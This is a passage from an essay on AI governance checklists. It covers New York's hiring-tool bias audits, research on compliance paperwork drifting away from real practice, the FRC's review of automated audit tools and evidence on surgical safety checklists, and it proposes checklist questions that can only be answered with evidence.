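
Wright and colleagues describe one possible example, an employer that posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups and later removed it from its website. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions. Either way, the auditor had no power over the decision. Federal discrimination law still applies, but it gives employers a reason to hide a bad ratio, since anyone who sues them could use it as evidence.

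Such an auditor lacks what American bank regulators call influence. People inside an organisation can lack it too. If the benefits office asks a junior analyst to complete its AI checklist the day before launch, the analyst could write "no" beside "Has the system been validated?" But the office has already signed the contract and trained the staff, and the analyst's manager chose the system, so the most likely outcome is a discussion about whether the vendor's demonstration counts as validation.

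### Paperwork apart from the work

Sociologists described this kind of behaviour long before AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, not because they help with the work. When the formal rules get in the way, people keep up the paperwork for outsiders and go on working as before. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, applied a similar idea to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). As audits spread to schools, hospitals and universities, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's own systems of control instead of its work, and organisations put more effort into being easy to audit.

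A certificate for an AI management system closely fits Power's description, so somebody else has to look at the outputs. The certificate still has some use, because an organisation with no controls is probably worse than a certified one.

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) practices. A committed governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching, but the data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One filled in only the part of a system design template that she needed for her own task, on data sources, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its assessments after the work was finished, solely to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible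 concerns, a data scientist replied at once that the project had none.

The study covered one organisation, and the researchers couldn't record meetings or watch people's daily work. But nobody in their account seems to have acted in bad faith. The data scientists had client deadlines, and the forms covered harms that seemed to apply to other people's projects.

Newer studies find the same tension. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop where developers reviewed the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They saw the point of some requirements and already met others without thinking of it as compliance, such as telling users when they were dealing with an AI. But they rated the benefit of the Act's technical documentation, beyond compliance itself, as "negligible". People who see little value in a document will probably write the shortest version that passes. *What We Know about Responsible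 AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research since about 2020, is a little more hopeful. It finds that documentation has become more standardised and often has designated staff. But teams still struggle to keep documents current as models change, ownership can be unclear, and practitioners worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise.

Nahar and colleagues then tested a remedy that keeps the form but changes how people approach it. Their tool, based on Microsoft's template for assessing AI's effects, uses a language model to write short stories about surprising ways the user's own project could hurt somebody. In one, a maintenance system learns that few people use the accessible elevator, so it keeps postponing repairs until a disabled employee gets trapped. Among 29 practitioners, those who saw these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those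 who saw ordinary stories, and found more kinds of harm. The study measured only what people did with the form, so it is unknown whether their systems became any safer. Still, it suggests that people give better answers to a question about their own project than to a general one about fairness.

### The list is finished but the system isn't

Most checklists are dated, and the system keeps changing after that date. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of a *model card*, a standard summary of what a model does and how well it performs. A card that gives a 3% rate of invented content will still give 3% after the rate in real use has climbed to 9%. The card still serves its purpose, which is to communicate what somebody measured at one time, but problems start when an organisation treats it as a continuing check.

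Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a ratio differed in the second year because the tool had changed or only because the applicants had.

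Large accounting firms have far more resources for this than most employers, so their record is informative. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest audit firms in Britain approve automated tools for use in audits. Most of the tools analysed data by conventional means, though some had begun to use AI. All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before they approved it. After that, the controls became looser:

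| What the FRC looked at | What it found |
|---|---|
| Effect of the tools on audit quality | No firm formally measured it |
| What firms did monitor | Mostly how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing |
| Targets | Generally none; one firm reported usage against targets |
| Limits of each tool | Two firms recorded them on the approval form; others put them in training or guidance |
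| When to approve a tool again | Usually after a change, which the tool's owner was expected to notice |
| Regular renewal | Two firms had owners confirm each year that nothing important had changed; one required renewal at least every three years |

The first row matters most. A firm may know that 400 audit teams used a tool without knowing whether those teams found more or fewer misstatements than they would have by other means. A usage target could make matters worse, because it rewards teams for using the tool whether or not it helps. Audit quality is hard to measure, though, and the firms told the FRC that they wanted to develop this area. The review reflects what they said in 2024, so some may have started doing so since.

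(The FRC's web version of the review carries a notice that an AI tool converted it from the PDF and that no human verified the conversion. That is at least a straight answer to the question of who checked.)

The FRC followed up in 2026 with guidance on generative and agentic AI. According to *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, the guidance offers a way to think about how much confidence an output deserves and leaves the choice of safeguards to professional judgement. Firms remain as accountable as before for the quality of their audits. Relying on judgement suits the variety of AI tools better than a fixed list would, but auditors can't judge a tool very well if nobody has measured how it affects audits.

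The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an outdated document can mislead. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues treat the crashes as a warning for AI, partly because Boeing updated the flight-control software and put it into use without adequate review. In March 2019 *The Seattle Times* reported that the original safety analysis had assumed the software could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, so anyone who relied on the original analysis was assessing a much weaker system than the one in the aircraft.

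### What happened with surgical checklists

People who defend checklists usually begin with surgery, and the evidence there is better than anything available for AI. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, looked at what happened when hospitals across a whole province adopted such lists:

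| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

In the eight hospitals, deaths fell by nearly half. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant.

Many Ontario teams may have ticked the list without really using it. The province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported nearly perfect compliance. Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that this lack of real use was probably why the lists had failed. The 2009 hospitals had volunteered for a research project and had local leaders who trained the teams. Even there, the share of patients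 who received all six basic safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from about 34% to 57%, though that rise means the list changed what people did in the operating room.

Another explanation is that Ontario had less room to improve, since its death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate afterwards. The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It compared each hospital only with its own past, so other improvements or the presence of researchers could account for some of the fall.

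The checklist may still have prevented some deaths in Ontario. The odds of death could plausibly have fallen by as much as 20% or risen by as much as 3%. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, from a check that takes a few minutes per operation. Urbach and colleagues can be fairly confident that the province-wide requirement did not repeat the near-halving of deaths seen in 2009.

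Even the best evidence for surgical checklists transfers poorly to many AI checklists because the items are so different. When a surgical team asks whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, several people in the room know the answer, and if it's no, someone can give the antibiotics straight away. The answer to "Has the AI system been validated?" depends on weeks of work that nobody in the meeting may have seen, and a "no" means a delay of at least a month. An item such as "Has someone looked up every event this report relies on?" is much more like the surgical kind, and could have helped West Midlands Police.

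### The case for lists

Checklists have practical advantages that their critics tend to overlook. They cost almost nothing, a new employee can learn one in an afternoon, and an inspector can see whether somebody completed it. A small council with no statistician can follow a page of instructions even if it can't build a validation department. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which drew on interviews with people in industry, found standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 too high-level for many of the problems its interviewees described, and proposed a practical checklist to supplement them.

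A checklist can also get people to do a step they would otherwise skip. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* claims that when systems discriminate, it is mostly because no process required anyone to test them for fairness before launch. Eticas is an audit firm with an obvious interest in saying so, but a mandatory item on a form would at least make someone consider whether to test.

Principles are the usual alternative to checklists, but an organisation that wants to do little may find them more comfortable. NIST lets users adopt as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like, so a company that adopts only one can truthfully say it uses the Playbook. The American bank regulators' move towards principles in April 2026 carries a similar risk.

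New York's experience supports defenders of checklists more than one might expect. The biggest gap in Local Law 144 is that the city left employers to judge whether the law covers a tool. The comptroller also criticised the enforcement department for not using its Enforcement Workbook, a formal procedure for reviewing companies. An inspector could quickly tick off several of the fixes that Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Employers would have to send each audit to a central public collection, post it at a standard web address, give the tool's version number and keep old reports online.

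These changes would make a bad audit easier to find, but would not stop anyone from producing one. Somebody would still have to read the report and notice that the scores were random. So checklists seem best suited to checking whether something exists, such as an audit, a log or a named owner, and poorly suited to judging how good it is.

Lawmakers could also regulate the result directly. *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions. An employer can't defend itself just by showing that it completed the paperwork. But somebody has to discover the discrimination first, which is hard without the kind of data an audit should contain. Connecticut's new law, which applies to hiring tools from October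 2027, requires notices from employers but no bias audit. That will be cheaper for employers, but outsiders will learn even less about how the tools perform.

### Three items rewritten

An organisation can keep the convenience of a list and still find out how well its system works, if it asks for facts that nobody can supply from memory. The benefits office might replace three common items as follows:

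| Typical item | Question that needs evidence | The benefits office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there human oversight? | Of the errors we planted this quarter, how many of each kind did reviewers catch, and how long did they have per summary? | 22 of 25 wrong amounts or dates, but 8 of 25 missing facts; 50 seconds |
| Has the system been validated? | How many outputs of the version now running did people outside the team score, against what, and which group had the worst error rate? | 400 summaries, against the full case files; disability claims, at 12.5% |
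| Is someone accountable for the system? | Who can stop it without the agreement of the people who bought it, and when did they last do so? | The head of claims, who took disability claims off the system after the validation |

Anyone in the office could truthfully answer "yes" to all three items on the left without opening a file, but the answers on the right would show a new manager where the weak spots are. The office should leave blank any cell it can't fill in, because "we don't know" is more useful to a manager than a tick.

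People can game these questions too. A team that wants a high catch rate could plant errors too obvious to miss, so the office should keep the planted summaries for an outsider to inspect. The second question also has to be answered again whenever the provider updates the model.

The third question is hard to answer if the system has never needed to be stopped. In that case, the office could hold a drill. On an ordinary workday, the head of claims would order the system off, and someone would time how long it took before caseworkers were writing summaries by hand. If carrying out the order required the vendor's help, or if nobody remembered how to write a summary, the office would want to know before it had to stop the system for real.
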